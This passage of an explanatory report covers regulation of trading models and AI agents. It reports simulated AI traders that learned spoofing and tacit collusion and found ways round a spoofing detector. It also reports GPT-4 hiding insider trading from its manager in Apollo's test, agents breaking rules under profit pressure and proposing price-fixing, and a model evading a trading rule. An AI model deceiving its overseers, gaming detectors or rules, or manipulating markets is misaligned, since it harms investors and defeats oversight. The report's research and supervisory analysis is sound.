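The PRA, by contrast, covers model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, and algorithmic trading in a separate statement, SS5/18, from 2018. Supervisory statements are not rules either, but the PRA uses them to explain how it expects firms to comply with its rules, and it does not promise to refrain from criticising firms that don't follow them.

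SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. It has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI. It also asks firms to consider applying parts of its approach to complex rule-based algorithms that are not models but materially affect business decisions. An elaborate order router might therefore receive some of the same scrutiny as a forecasting model.

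The two countries differ most on accountability. SR 26-2 recommends clear roles and leaves the bank to assign them. Under SS1/23, the regulator expects a firm to make a particular senior manager responsible for its whole model-risk framework. If a trading model failed because nobody had validated it, the regulator would know whom to question, but it would still have to prove that this manager had not taken reasonable steps.

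SS5/18 covers trading algorithms whether or not they contain a model, so it applies to a bank's simple router, which SR 26-2 would probably exclude. It also covers spot currency trading. Under SS5/18, a firm's board should approve its approach to algorithmic trading, and the firm should identify the senior managers responsible for it. The firm should also keep inventories of its algorithms and their risk controls, and staff from all the relevant functions should approve an algorithm before its release.

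| | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | SS5/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Models | Models | Trading algorithms |
| Simple rule-based software | Excluded | Considered if complex and material | Covered if it trades |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Covered if it trades |
| Named senior manager | Not required | Expected | Expected |
| Principal trading firms | Not covered | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

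Wider coverage does not guarantee better controls. SS5/18 had been in force for almost four years when Citigroup's London desk sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and the desk still had no hard block on the value of a basket. The FCA, not the PRA, supervises most principal trading firms in Britain, so neither statement applies to them, though RTS 6 does.

### When the model keeps learning

Model-risk methods work best when the desk uses the same model that validators examined. A firm can ensure this by freezing the model after approval. But markets change, and a forecast built on last year's prices may become less accurate. Many firms therefore retrain their models at intervals, and some systems can adjust continuously as new data arrive.

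If a firm retrains a model periodically, it can test each new version before release. A system that updates itself after every trade may go through thousands of versions in a day, too many for a person to examine each one. Validators can still test the learning process by checking which data it uses, how far it may change the system's behaviour, and whether it returns to a safe version when results deteriorate. They would then be approving a range of possible behaviour, some of which nobody has observed.

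Frequent retraining can also produce a series of small recalibrations that add up to an untested material change, which ESMA warns about. Suppose validators approve a system that sells 100 shares in response to a certain price movement. The firm retrains it every week and treats a change of more than 10 per cent from the previous version as material. Each week the response grows by 3 per cent, so no single change reaches the threshold. After 26 weeks the system sells 216 shares in the same situation, more than twice the approved number.

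The firm could catch this by comparing each version with the last one it validated, since the difference would pass 10 per cent in the fourth week. But the comparison covers only the situations the firm thinks to test. Retraining during a calm year could change how the model responds to a crash without changing how it responds to ordinary price movements, and the firm would not notice unless its tests included a crash.

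Some changes may also happen outside the firm. SR 26-2 notes that a vendor might not disclose a model's code, data or methods, and expects banks to monitor such models and analyse their results anyway. If a trading agent uses a language model that its supplier updates, the agent's behaviour could change overnight without anyone at the bank touching it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests adapting the scope and frequency of checks for systems that depend on continuously updated models. The FMSB argues for monitoring outputs, which works even when the firm cannot see what changed.

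### Two Sigma's altered models

At Two Sigma, a large American hedge fund manager, a person changed approved models without anyone checking. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, the firm's staff had recognised weaknesses in its control of live models by March 2019. Many employees could alter a database that held settings for those models, so a modeller could change how a model behaved after the firm had approved it. Two Sigma did not deal with the weaknesses until August 2023.

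Jian Wu, a modeller at Two Sigma, made unauthorised changes to at least fourteen of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The SEC alleges that Wu told the firm the models produced unique forecasts, when the changes made them largely copy the forecasts of its other models. As a result, the firm bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

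Some clients earned about $165 million less than they otherwise would have, and Two Sigma repaid them. Other clients' funds earned more than $400 million extra. Because many of the altered positions were profitable, a check only for losses could have missed much of the problem.

SR 11-7 did not apply to Two Sigma, which is not a bank, but parts of its approach might have helped. Supervisors ask banks to consider how their models depend on each other, and regularly comparing forecasts might have shown that those from supposedly original models were correlated. SR 26-2 also warns about conflicts of interest in how banks assign responsibilities. Wu's pay depended partly on what his models appeared to contribute, which was a good reason for someone else to measure that contribution. The simplest remedy would have been to restrict access to the models' settings and record every change.

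The SEC found that Two Sigma had failed to adopt adequate written policies on the weaknesses and failed to supervise the modeller. It also found that the firm's separation agreements had broken whistleblower protection rules. Two Sigma's two advisory companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. They were the only parties to the order, which imposed no penalty on the managers who had left the weaknesses in place for more than four years.

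Two Sigma dismissed Wu in 2024. In September 2025 the SEC brought civil fraud charges against him, and federal prosecutors announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors said Wu gained $23.5 million in pay from the alleged scheme, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described him as a fugitive in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, and no trial is known to have taken place since.

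The allegations against Wu rest on secret changes and false statements to his employer. If automatic retraining had made the fourteen models converge on the same forecasts, the clients could have held the same unintended positions, but there would have been no deception to prosecute. Investigators would have had to ask who approved the retraining, what limits that person set, and whether anyone was comparing the models with the versions the firm originally approved.

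## Can a trading system learn manipulation or collusion that nobody programmed?

In the Two Sigma case, prosecutors could point to a person who had allegedly changed the models on purpose. But a system that learns from its own trading could adopt a prohibited strategy without anyone writing, choosing or noticing it. In simulated markets, researchers have shown that a single system can learn manipulation and that several can learn to collude. There is no known documented case in a live market.

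### Why a reward for profit can favour spoofing

A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for trading profit receives the same reward for a dollar earned by misleading other traders as for one earned by a good forecast.

Suppose the system has to sell 1,000 shares. It can simply sell them, or it can first place orders to buy 50,000 shares slightly below the market price and cancel them after the sale. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids, so the 1,000 shares sell for $0.02 more each, a gain of $20. The system can lose money if somebody fills its buy orders before it cancels them. If this happens once in 1,000 attempts and costs $0.05 a share, the expected loss is 0.001 × 50,000 × $0.05 = $2.50. On average, the misleading orders add $17.50 to the reward.

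The system can learn this without any concept of deception. During training it tries some actions at random, and sooner or later it places a large buy order shortly before a sale. The sale earns more than usual, so the system becomes more likely to repeat the sequence.

Whether spoofing is profitable depends on the market. If the chance of a fill rose above 0.8 per cent, the expected loss would exceed $20 and the system would do better to sell honestly. Placing the orders further from the current price makes a fill less likely but also weakens their effect. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), a study of cryptocurrency exchanges, found that the effect fades quickly with distance, but that even orders far from the best price can move the market noticeably for a short time.

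The firm could subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a detector scores each sequence of orders from 0 (honest trading) to 1 (obvious spoofing), and the penalty is $30 times the score. A huge buy order canceled right after a sale scores 0.9, so the $27 penalty turns the $17.50 advantage into a $9.50 loss. However, the system may then learn that many small buy orders also raise the price, by $0.014 a share. If the firm trained its detector on large orders, the detector might score the small ones only 0.1.

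| Way of selling | Gain on the sale | Expected loss from fills | Reward without penalty | Penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading orders | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One large misleading order | $20 | $2.50 | $17.50 | $27 | −$9.50 |
| Many small misleading orders | $14 | $2.50 | $11.50 | $3 | $8.50 |

The penalty only moves the system from one kind of spoofing to another, because it covers only the conduct that somebody thought to measure. The firm could raise the penalty until the small orders were no longer profitable, which would take a penalty of more than $115 times the score. But honest market makers also cancel orders all the time, and a detector would give some of their ordinary behaviour a score of 0.1 too.

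Computer scientists call this problem specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator, illustrates it with a program that researchers trained to win a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles to collect bonus points instead of heading for the finish line.

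### Manipulation in simulated markets

Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) describes an artificial market with 900 simple traders and one program, which was a list of 800 actions. Each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta gave the program no trading strategies to choose from. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists and ran each one through the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists and remade the others by combining pieces of those 400 and adding random changes. It repeated this for 1,500 generations.

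Under the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which pushed up the price. Trend-following traders then kept the price rising, and the program sold its shares at the higher price. Mizuta also ran a version in which the program's orders had no effect on prices, as in a test on historical data. Under the best list in that version, the program mostly bought shares when they were priced below their fundamental value.

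A system trained only on past prices therefore cannot learn that manipulation is profitable. For the same reason, testing a system on past prices would not reveal manipulation it had learned elsewhere. To detect that, a firm needs a simulation in which other traders react, but a system can also learn to exploit other traders in such a simulation.

Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, to show that such learning was possible rather than to measure how often it would happen. Every list of actions faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the program could fit its actions to one particular market. The settings also let past price changes count up to 100 times as much as fundamental value in the traders' forecasts, which may have made the traders easy to lead.

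In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) studied spoofing itself in a more realistic market. It had 500 traders who placed largely random orders, 500 who traded on their own estimates of value, and 10 high-frequency traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. The high-frequency traders were the likely victims of spoofing because false orders distort that balance.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector. He then replaced the program with a learning agent that could buy at the market price, place buy orders slightly below it, cancel them, sell or wait. The agent's reward was profit minus small transaction costs, and nothing steered it towards spoofing. Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days, tested it over another ten, and repeated the experiment ten times.

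| Trading agent | Average profit | Average detector score | Average result for the high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that could not place or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing rules written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner free to use every action | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with a penalty on suspicious profits | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
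| Learner steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted learner discovered spoofing and earned more than the rule-based spoofing strategy Byrd had written. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably when other traders filled its misleading orders.

Byrd tried two remedies. One multiplied the profit on each successful trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The other made the agent less likely to choose an action if the detector scored it as suspicious given the agent's recent orders. Each cut the detector's score by about 90% or more, and the agents still made good profits.

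Byrd concluded that these agents had learned to profit without spoofing, but acknowledged that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises. The last column shows that the high-frequency traders lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the honest rules, which is a reason for caution. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rules lacked, or they may have kept misleading others in a way that the detector scored as harmless. The detector's scores cannot show which explanation is right, because the same detector guided the agents.

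Removing the ability to place and cancel waiting orders prevented spoofing altogether but eliminated most of the profit. A firm could restrict an execution algorithm this way, but a market maker has to post and cancel quotes to do its job.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a further experiment, which removed the other traders and kept only the way prices respond to orders. In this market, large orders move the price less per share than small ones. Under the paper's settings, ten separate purchases of one unit raise the price ten times as much as a single purchase does, while selling all ten units at once lowers it by only about 1.3 times the effect of that single purchase. A trader can therefore drive up the price by buying gradually, then sell quickly before it falls back. This is profitable if the price rises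 enough to cover the trading costs.

The researchers compared two ways of finding such a strategy. One used the correct formula for the market but had to estimate its parameters from a limited sample of trades. The other was a reinforcement-learning agent that learned from the same amount of data without a formula. In moderately volatile markets, the agent found profitable manipulation and did better than the formula. The formula did better in calm markets, where its estimates were very accurate. In highly volatile markets, neither method could find the opportunity.

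This matters for accountability because someone using the formula has to write down how orders move prices and then look for the most profitable sequence. With reinforcement learning, nobody has to do this. Tsaknaki and colleagues contrast their agent with the one in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early model of spoofing in which the researchers defined the manipulative actions and the agent learned only when to use them.

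The agent in the 2026 experiment, however, could profit only by moving the price itself, because it had to begin and end with no shares and the market had no other predictable price movements. Mizuta's and Byrd's markets also contained traders whom a program could profit by misleading. All three experiments show that learning systems can find such opportunities, but they do not show how often these arise in real markets.

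### What two traders gain by holding back

Collusion, unlike manipulation, requires at least two systems. In tacit collusion, competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Shops might do this by keeping prices high. Traders with valuable information can do it by trading less.

Suppose two traders know that an asset now priced at $10 will pay out $13 at the end of the day. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

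| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $12.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 75 | 75 | $11.50 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
| 100 | 75 | $11.75 | $125.00 | $93.75 |

If both buy 100 shares, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. If both hold back and buy 75, each earns $112.50, the most both could earn by colluding. But then either can earn $125 by returning to 100 shares, at the other's expense. The arrangement lasts only if something stops both of them from doing this.

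Economists use an index, (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), to measure how close traders' profits come to those of a cartel. π is the profit they earn, π_N is their profit under competition, and π_M is their profit as a perfect cartel. The index is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the two traders earned $109.40 each on average, the index would be (109.40 − 100)/(112.50 − 100), or about 0.75. An index that high can reflect a modest gain, here 9.4 per cent over the competitive profit.

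Many experiments on collusion use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action in each situation it can recognise. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

In this formula, π is the profit the program has just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for the next situation. The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95, the old value is 100, the profit is 20 and the highest value for the next situation is 100. The new value is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (20 + 95) = 100.15. The program usually chooses the action with the highest value, but it sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues.

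### Punishment and bad luck

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether such programs would learn to hold back in a securities market. In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades and then expires. Two programs know what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, but not who sent them.

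Each program receives the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value, and chooses among 15 order sizes. It is not told that it has a rival and cannot communicate with one. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

When there was little noise trading, the index reached about 0.75, and the programs earned roughly 10 per cent more than they would have under competition. They traded cautiously as long as the price moved moderately. After a large price movement, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced their profits, and then became cautious again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A trader who abandons caution first moves the price, and then loses more from the aggressive trading that follows than it gained.

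To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues tested trained programs by adding unexpected orders to the noise trading. Orders equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual trade produced no reaction on average, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced a similar burst of aggressive trading. When they forced one trained program to trade harder for a single period, it earned more in that period, but in the next both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When they hid the previous price from the programs during learning, the index fell to zero.

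The programs learned this without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both acted mostly at random, aggressive trading paid well. Once both traded aggressively all the time, it paid badly, and the value they recorded for it in their tables fell. Holding back eventually became the better choice after a moderate price movement, and when both held back, the next movement was moderate too. After large movements, aggressive trading still had the highest value, so the programs kept doing it, which acted as the punishment.

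With a lot of noise trading, a program could no longer tell from the price whether the other had stopped cooperating, and punishment disappeared. The programs still earned more than the competitive profit, because they had all wrongly given up on large orders. Suppose a large order earns $12 on average and a small one $10. A run of bad luck may reduce a program's estimate for the large order to $5. The program then stops choosing it and almost never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. A run of good luck does less lasting damage, because the program keeps choosing the order it overrates and soon learns its true value. Noise affects large orders most, so the programs wrongly abandon them more often than small ones. Each program would earn more by placing large orders, but they all benefit as long as none does.

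Dou and colleagues call these two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". Changes in the market affect them differently.

| Change | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Weaker, then impossible | Stronger |
| More programs | Generally weaker | Weaker |
| Programs give future profits more weight | Stronger | Almost no effect |
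| One program trades harder for one period | Both trade aggressively afterwards | The other does not react |

As noise increases from a very low level, the index therefore first falls and then rises again. If few investors ignore news, only the shared bias occurs, however little noise there is. Both routes made prices less informative and the market less liquid. The investors who ignored news bore almost all the cost when there was little noise, but the random traders bore part of it when there was more.

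Limiting what a program can remember would guard against collusion that relies on punishment, because the program could not detect the behavior it would punish. But Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may be more prone to the learning bias, so the rule could replace one form of collusion with the other.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by its results, meaning that traders earn more than they would under competition and that any one of them could gain for a while at the others' expense by acting differently. Brown's objection fits the ordinary meaning of the word, especially for the learning bias, where no trader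 punishes another. But the choice of word doesn't change how much the investors on the other side of the trades lose.

Training time is a more practical objection. The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, that would take from 231 days to almost 1,600 years of uninterrupted trading. Dou and colleagues reply that firms commonly train such systems in simulated markets before using them, so training time matters less than it seems. This only partly answers the objection, because their two programs learned by trading with each other, while a firm's simulation relies on the firm's guess at how rivals behave. It is uncertain whether systems trained separately would still cooperate in the same market.

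Newer methods also learn much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by a more modern type of algorithm. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about 14 hours at one period per second. In 36 per cent of the simulations, they also learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for one period. The simulated market had predictable demand and no noise traders, so learning would probably take longer in a securities market.

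Most markets also have more than two informed traders. Dou and colleagues tried up to nine, and collusion generally weakened as the number grew. Collusion may be negligible in the market for a heavily traded share, where many firms compete. But some markets have only a few important dealers, and the AFM expects the cost of data and computing power to concentrate AI-driven trading in a few firms. There may also be fewer independent competitors than firms. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, notes that agents trained on similar data, or built on the same language model, may make the same errors.

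The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one. Each asset existed for one period, the rules never changed, and each program chose from a short list of order sizes. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They varied many details, and the results held when the market maker was itself a learning program. Giving the traders more information about the past made punishment more effective. None of these variations tests what happens when the market itself keeps changing, which could prevent the programs from ever settling on a strategy. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports a similar effect among market makers. Cont and Xiong used deep reinforcement learning to simulate competing market makers, and their agents settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

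The hardest objection to answer is that no new traders can enter these markets. In the example with two traders, a third who also bought 75 shares would push the price to $12.25 and halve the other two traders' profits, from $112.50 to $56.25 each. Profits above the competitive level should attract such rivals. The experiments with up to nine programs suggest what entry might do, but the number of programs in each experiment stayed fixed while they learned. In defence of the result, the programs profit from knowing the asset's value in advance, and a newcomer would need equally good information. Tacit collusion is therefore most plausible where few firms have the necessary data and technology and new competitors cannot easily copy them.

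### Two agents in the corporate bond market

The market for medium-sized companies' bonds fits the first description fairly well, and the FMSB used it as an illustrative case in its 2026 review. In that case, two large dealers independently use reinforcement-learning agents to make markets in the same bonds. Each agent sets its own prices, order sizes and the gap between its buying and selling prices, with little human input, and keeps learning from the results.

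Besides the spoofing already described, the FMSB sees two ways the agents could disrupt the market without manipulating it. If both respond to the same signal, they may stop offering to trade at the same moment and cause a sudden price swing. An agent may also respond to the effect of its own orders as if it were new information. Its buying raises the price, and the rise leads it to buy more, which pushes the price up again.

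The FMSB says the risk of collusion may appear greater with AI agents but is in principle no different from the risk with two human traders, or with two firms whose conventional algorithms react to market data. It regards the risks in this case as high but of familiar types, and relies on independent controls to detect prohibited patterns of behaviour. However, it concedes that so much autonomy would make it harder, under the existing rules, to test a system and to judge whether its controls are reasonably designed.

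The AFM is more worried about whether safeguards will last. It warns that building rules against harmful conduct into the reward may not fully prevent it, and that later training can weaken the protection. The AFM wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and after each retraining, and to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the reward and every human intervention. It also wants regulators to monitor how these systems trade in practice rather than rely only on the constraints firms have built in.

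The AFM and the FMSB both hold people responsible for what their systems do, want actual behaviour to be monitored, and describe fully autonomous trading as more a future possibility than a present practice. They differ mainly on whether existing controls are sufficient. The FMSB's member firms would bear the cost of new requirements, while a supervisor like the AFM has reason to plan for problems that have not yet occurred. Some legal scholars go further than the AFM. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that AI trading could lead to manipulation or tacit collusion regardless of human intent, and that existing safeguards are inadequate. Whether unintended manipulation or collusion is unlawful is a separate question.

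The FMSB's comparison with human traders is also weaker than it sounds. Dou and colleagues note that case histories and experiments suggest people usually need to communicate to sustain collusion, which can leave messages and witnesses. In the simulations, the programs colluded without communicating, so an investigator would have only their orders and trades to examine.

Detective controls are better suited to spoofing than to collusion. A spoofer places and cancels orders, and the firm's surveillance can find that pattern. Traders who collude by holding back send fewer or smaller orders than they otherwise would, and each order looks normal. A dealer sees only its own agent's quotes and cannot easily tell a collusive price from a cautious one.

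### Has it happened?

No regulator or researcher is known to have documented a live trading system learning manipulation or collusion by itself. The AFM, in discussing self-learning algorithms, cites academic research and the boat-racing game but no incidents at trading firms. The FMSB calls unintended spoofing "conceptually possible". Michael Coscia's software spoofed a real market, but it was designed to do so.

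The reason there is no case may be that firms seldom let learning systems trade with so much freedom, or that pre-trade controls and surveillance have stopped the few that went wrong. Learning systems are already used for narrower tasks. Dou and colleagues mention a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning and has SEC approval.

Cases may also have occurred without anyone recognising them. A firm that finds its algorithm spoofing may switch it off and treat the problem as a software fault. An outsider who sees the orders cannot tell whether a person designed the strategy or the system discovered it. Tacit collusion would be harder still to identify, because nobody knows exactly what prices competition would have produced. Economists have found suspicious patterns in market data before. In 1994, Christie and Schultz asked why Nasdaq's human market makers avoided quoting prices in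 odd eighths of a dollar.

An investigator with access to the trading systems could run the most direct test, which Dou and colleagues used. It makes one agent trade more aggressively for a moment in a simulation to see whether the other punishes it. For the two bond dealers, this would require the exact version of each agent that was trading at the time. Neither dealer could run the test alone, because it would not have its competitor's software. A supervisor could obtain both agents, but only if the firms had kept those versions.

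## What do AI agents do when they are given a trading account?

The learning systems in those simulations found profitable trades through trial and error, whereas an AI agent built on a language model can start from a sentence its owner types. In 2026, American retail platforms began letting customers give such agents money and permission to trade. The broker Public started rolling out its version on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

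At a trading firm, developers, traders, risk managers and compliance staff share supervision, but a retail customer who uses an agent may have to do all of it alone, in their spare time and on a phone.

### From a sentence to an order

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds software that lets the model use tools, which are functions in other programs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software passes it to the right program and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Robinhood offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer adds a link to an AI platform such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate account for the agent.

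Suppose the customer asks for $500 of a particular company's shares. With the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent could proceed as follows:

1. It searches for the company's name and finds the ticker, the short code for its shares.
2. It checks how much money the account holds and what the shares cost.
3. It simulates the order and reads any warnings that Robinhood returns.
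4. It shows the customer the order and waits for approval, if the customer wants to approve trades.
5. It places the order.
6. It checks whether the order has traded, and can cancel it if it hasn't.

Simulating an order and placing one are separate tools, so a careless agent might skip the third step.

Some limits on the agent hold whatever the model outputs. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in its own, so it cannot spend savings held elsewhere. Its orders must also pass the pre-trade controls that the market access rule requires of brokers. But if the customer tells the agent never to put more than a tenth of the money in one company's shares, that limit holds only as long as the model follows it.

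### Choices the customer never made

One of Robinhood's sample instructions for the agent is to read news and industry reports and "build a portfolio that represents little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If a customer with $10,000 in the account sends it, the agent must settle at least seven questions that the customer did not answer.

| Question | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer |
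|---|---|---|
| What is "little-known"? | Worth less than $2 billion | Followed by fewer than five analysts |
| What is in the supply chain? | Makers of chip equipment | Power and cooling companies too |
| How many companies? | 5 | 20 |
| How much money? | All $10,000 | $5,000, with the rest left in cash |
| How much in each company? | $2,000 | $250 |
| What type of order? | A market order, at whatever price is available | A limit order, with a maximum price |
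| When to sell? | When the customer asks | After a 10 per cent fall |

Both agents followed the instruction, but if one company's shares halve overnight, before either agent can sell, the first portfolio loses $1,000, or 10 per cent of the account, and the second loses $125.

The type of order matters too, because little-known shares often have few sellers. Suppose 100 shares are on offer at $4.00 and the next 400 at $4.20. An agent that sends a market order for 500 shares pays $2,080. One that sets a limit of $4.00 buys only 100 and has to decide what to do about the other 400.

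Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. An agent could take this to mean one purchase a day, or one purchase each time it checks and finds the price down that much. Under the second reading, an agent that checks every minute would spend $5,000 in 50 minutes if the price stayed down.

Customers who approve each order still make only part of the decision. They can reject any of five proposed orders, but they would have to ask which companies the agent left out and why it chose $2,000 for each order instead of $250. A customer who knew enough to ask might have given a less vague instruction in the first place. Once the customer taps "approve", the record shows a human decision, although the agent made most of the choices.

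### An insider tip and a false report

Agents are meant to fill in missing details, but not to break rules they have been given. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested whether an agent would break such a rule. The researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that it was an autonomous trader at an invented firm. A manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, the agent's searches for safe trades failed, and a colleague forecast a downturn. Then another employee passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had been told that the manager disapproved of insider trading.

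GPT-4 traded on the tip in about 75 per cent of runs. In about 90 per cent of those cases, it hid the real reason for the trade in its report to the manager, typically by citing market analysis instead. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, GPT-4 usually said no. Instructions that explicitly forbade insider trading made it less common but did not eliminate it.

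The researchers wrote the firm, the market and the emails as text and designed the scenario to produce this behaviour, so its rates do not predict how often a customer's agent would do the same. The more lasting finding is that the manager received a plausible account of a legitimate trade, and would have needed the agent's private reasoning or the employee's message to tell that it was false.

Later tests cover newer models, though most are not about trading. In 2025, researchers at Apollo reused the insider-trading scenario with Llama 3.3, an open model, to test whether a detector could recognise deception from the model's internal activity. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports that the detector distinguished honest from deceptive answers well but was not yet a robust defence. A broker could not use such a detector on an outside agent, because the broker sees only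 the agent's requests.

Training can reduce concealment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI measured how often models secretly withheld or distorted information across many different tests. Training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against such conduct cut the rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which by itself improved their behaviour, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

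Pressure to hit a target can still lead AI agents to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, first published in December 2025, tested twelve models on 40 workplace tasks in which breaking a rule could improve a performance figure. The models' rates of rule-breaking ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, and nine of the twelve were between 30 and 50 per cent. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The agent proposed price-fixing to its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

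A retail customer who types "make as much as you can" gives an agent much the same instruction. Because the models differed widely, the customer's choice of AI platform may matter as much as the wording. Andon's agent appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### Six models with the same orders

Contests with real money avoid the problem of simulated markets. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures with borrowed money. All had the same instructions and price data, and no person approved their trades. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most.

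A contest of two and a half weeks with one account per model is too short and small to show which model trades better, but it is more informative about how the models handle risk. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025) describes consistent differences in how large the models' positions were, how often they traded and how willing they were to bet on falling prices, though nobody had asked for these differences. A customer who chooses a model for another reason, such as how well it writes, is therefore also choosing its attitude to risk.

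The models also made mistakes in following instructions. In early trials, several read a list of prices in the wrong order, although the prompt stated the order, and they traded so often that fees consumed their returns. Some misread or contradicted their own exit plans. When Nof1 tried a rule against choosing "hold" more than three times in a row, one model got around it by choosing another neutral action and then going back to holding.

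Agents appear more obedient in simulations. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira put language-model agents in an artificial stock market and told each one to act as, for example, a value investor or a market maker. The agents followed their strategies consistently, but Lopez-Lira noted that similar prompts could make many agents behave alike and so destabilise a market.

An agent that follows its owner's strategy can still take dangerous risks if its information is wrong. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested trading agents by tampering with one part at a time, such as the data they received. Small changes could lead an agent to put nearly all its money in a few assets or to build up runaway positions.

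An owner might also let the agent decide how much to stake. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models played a slot machine that returned on average 90 cents for each dollar bet. They went bankrupt more often when they could choose the size of their bets than when every bet was the same. A slot machine is a poor stand-in for a share, but stakes can be limited in trading too, because software outside the model can enforce a maximum order size that the model cannot override.

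### What Robinhood's customers agree to

Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading as a trial version limited to shares. An agent could buy shares and sell those it held, but could not bet on falling prices, so it could lose no more than the customer had deposited. Options followed soon afterwards, and the product now also covers cryptocurrency, according to Finder. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so an agent allowed to use them could lose more than the customer deposited.

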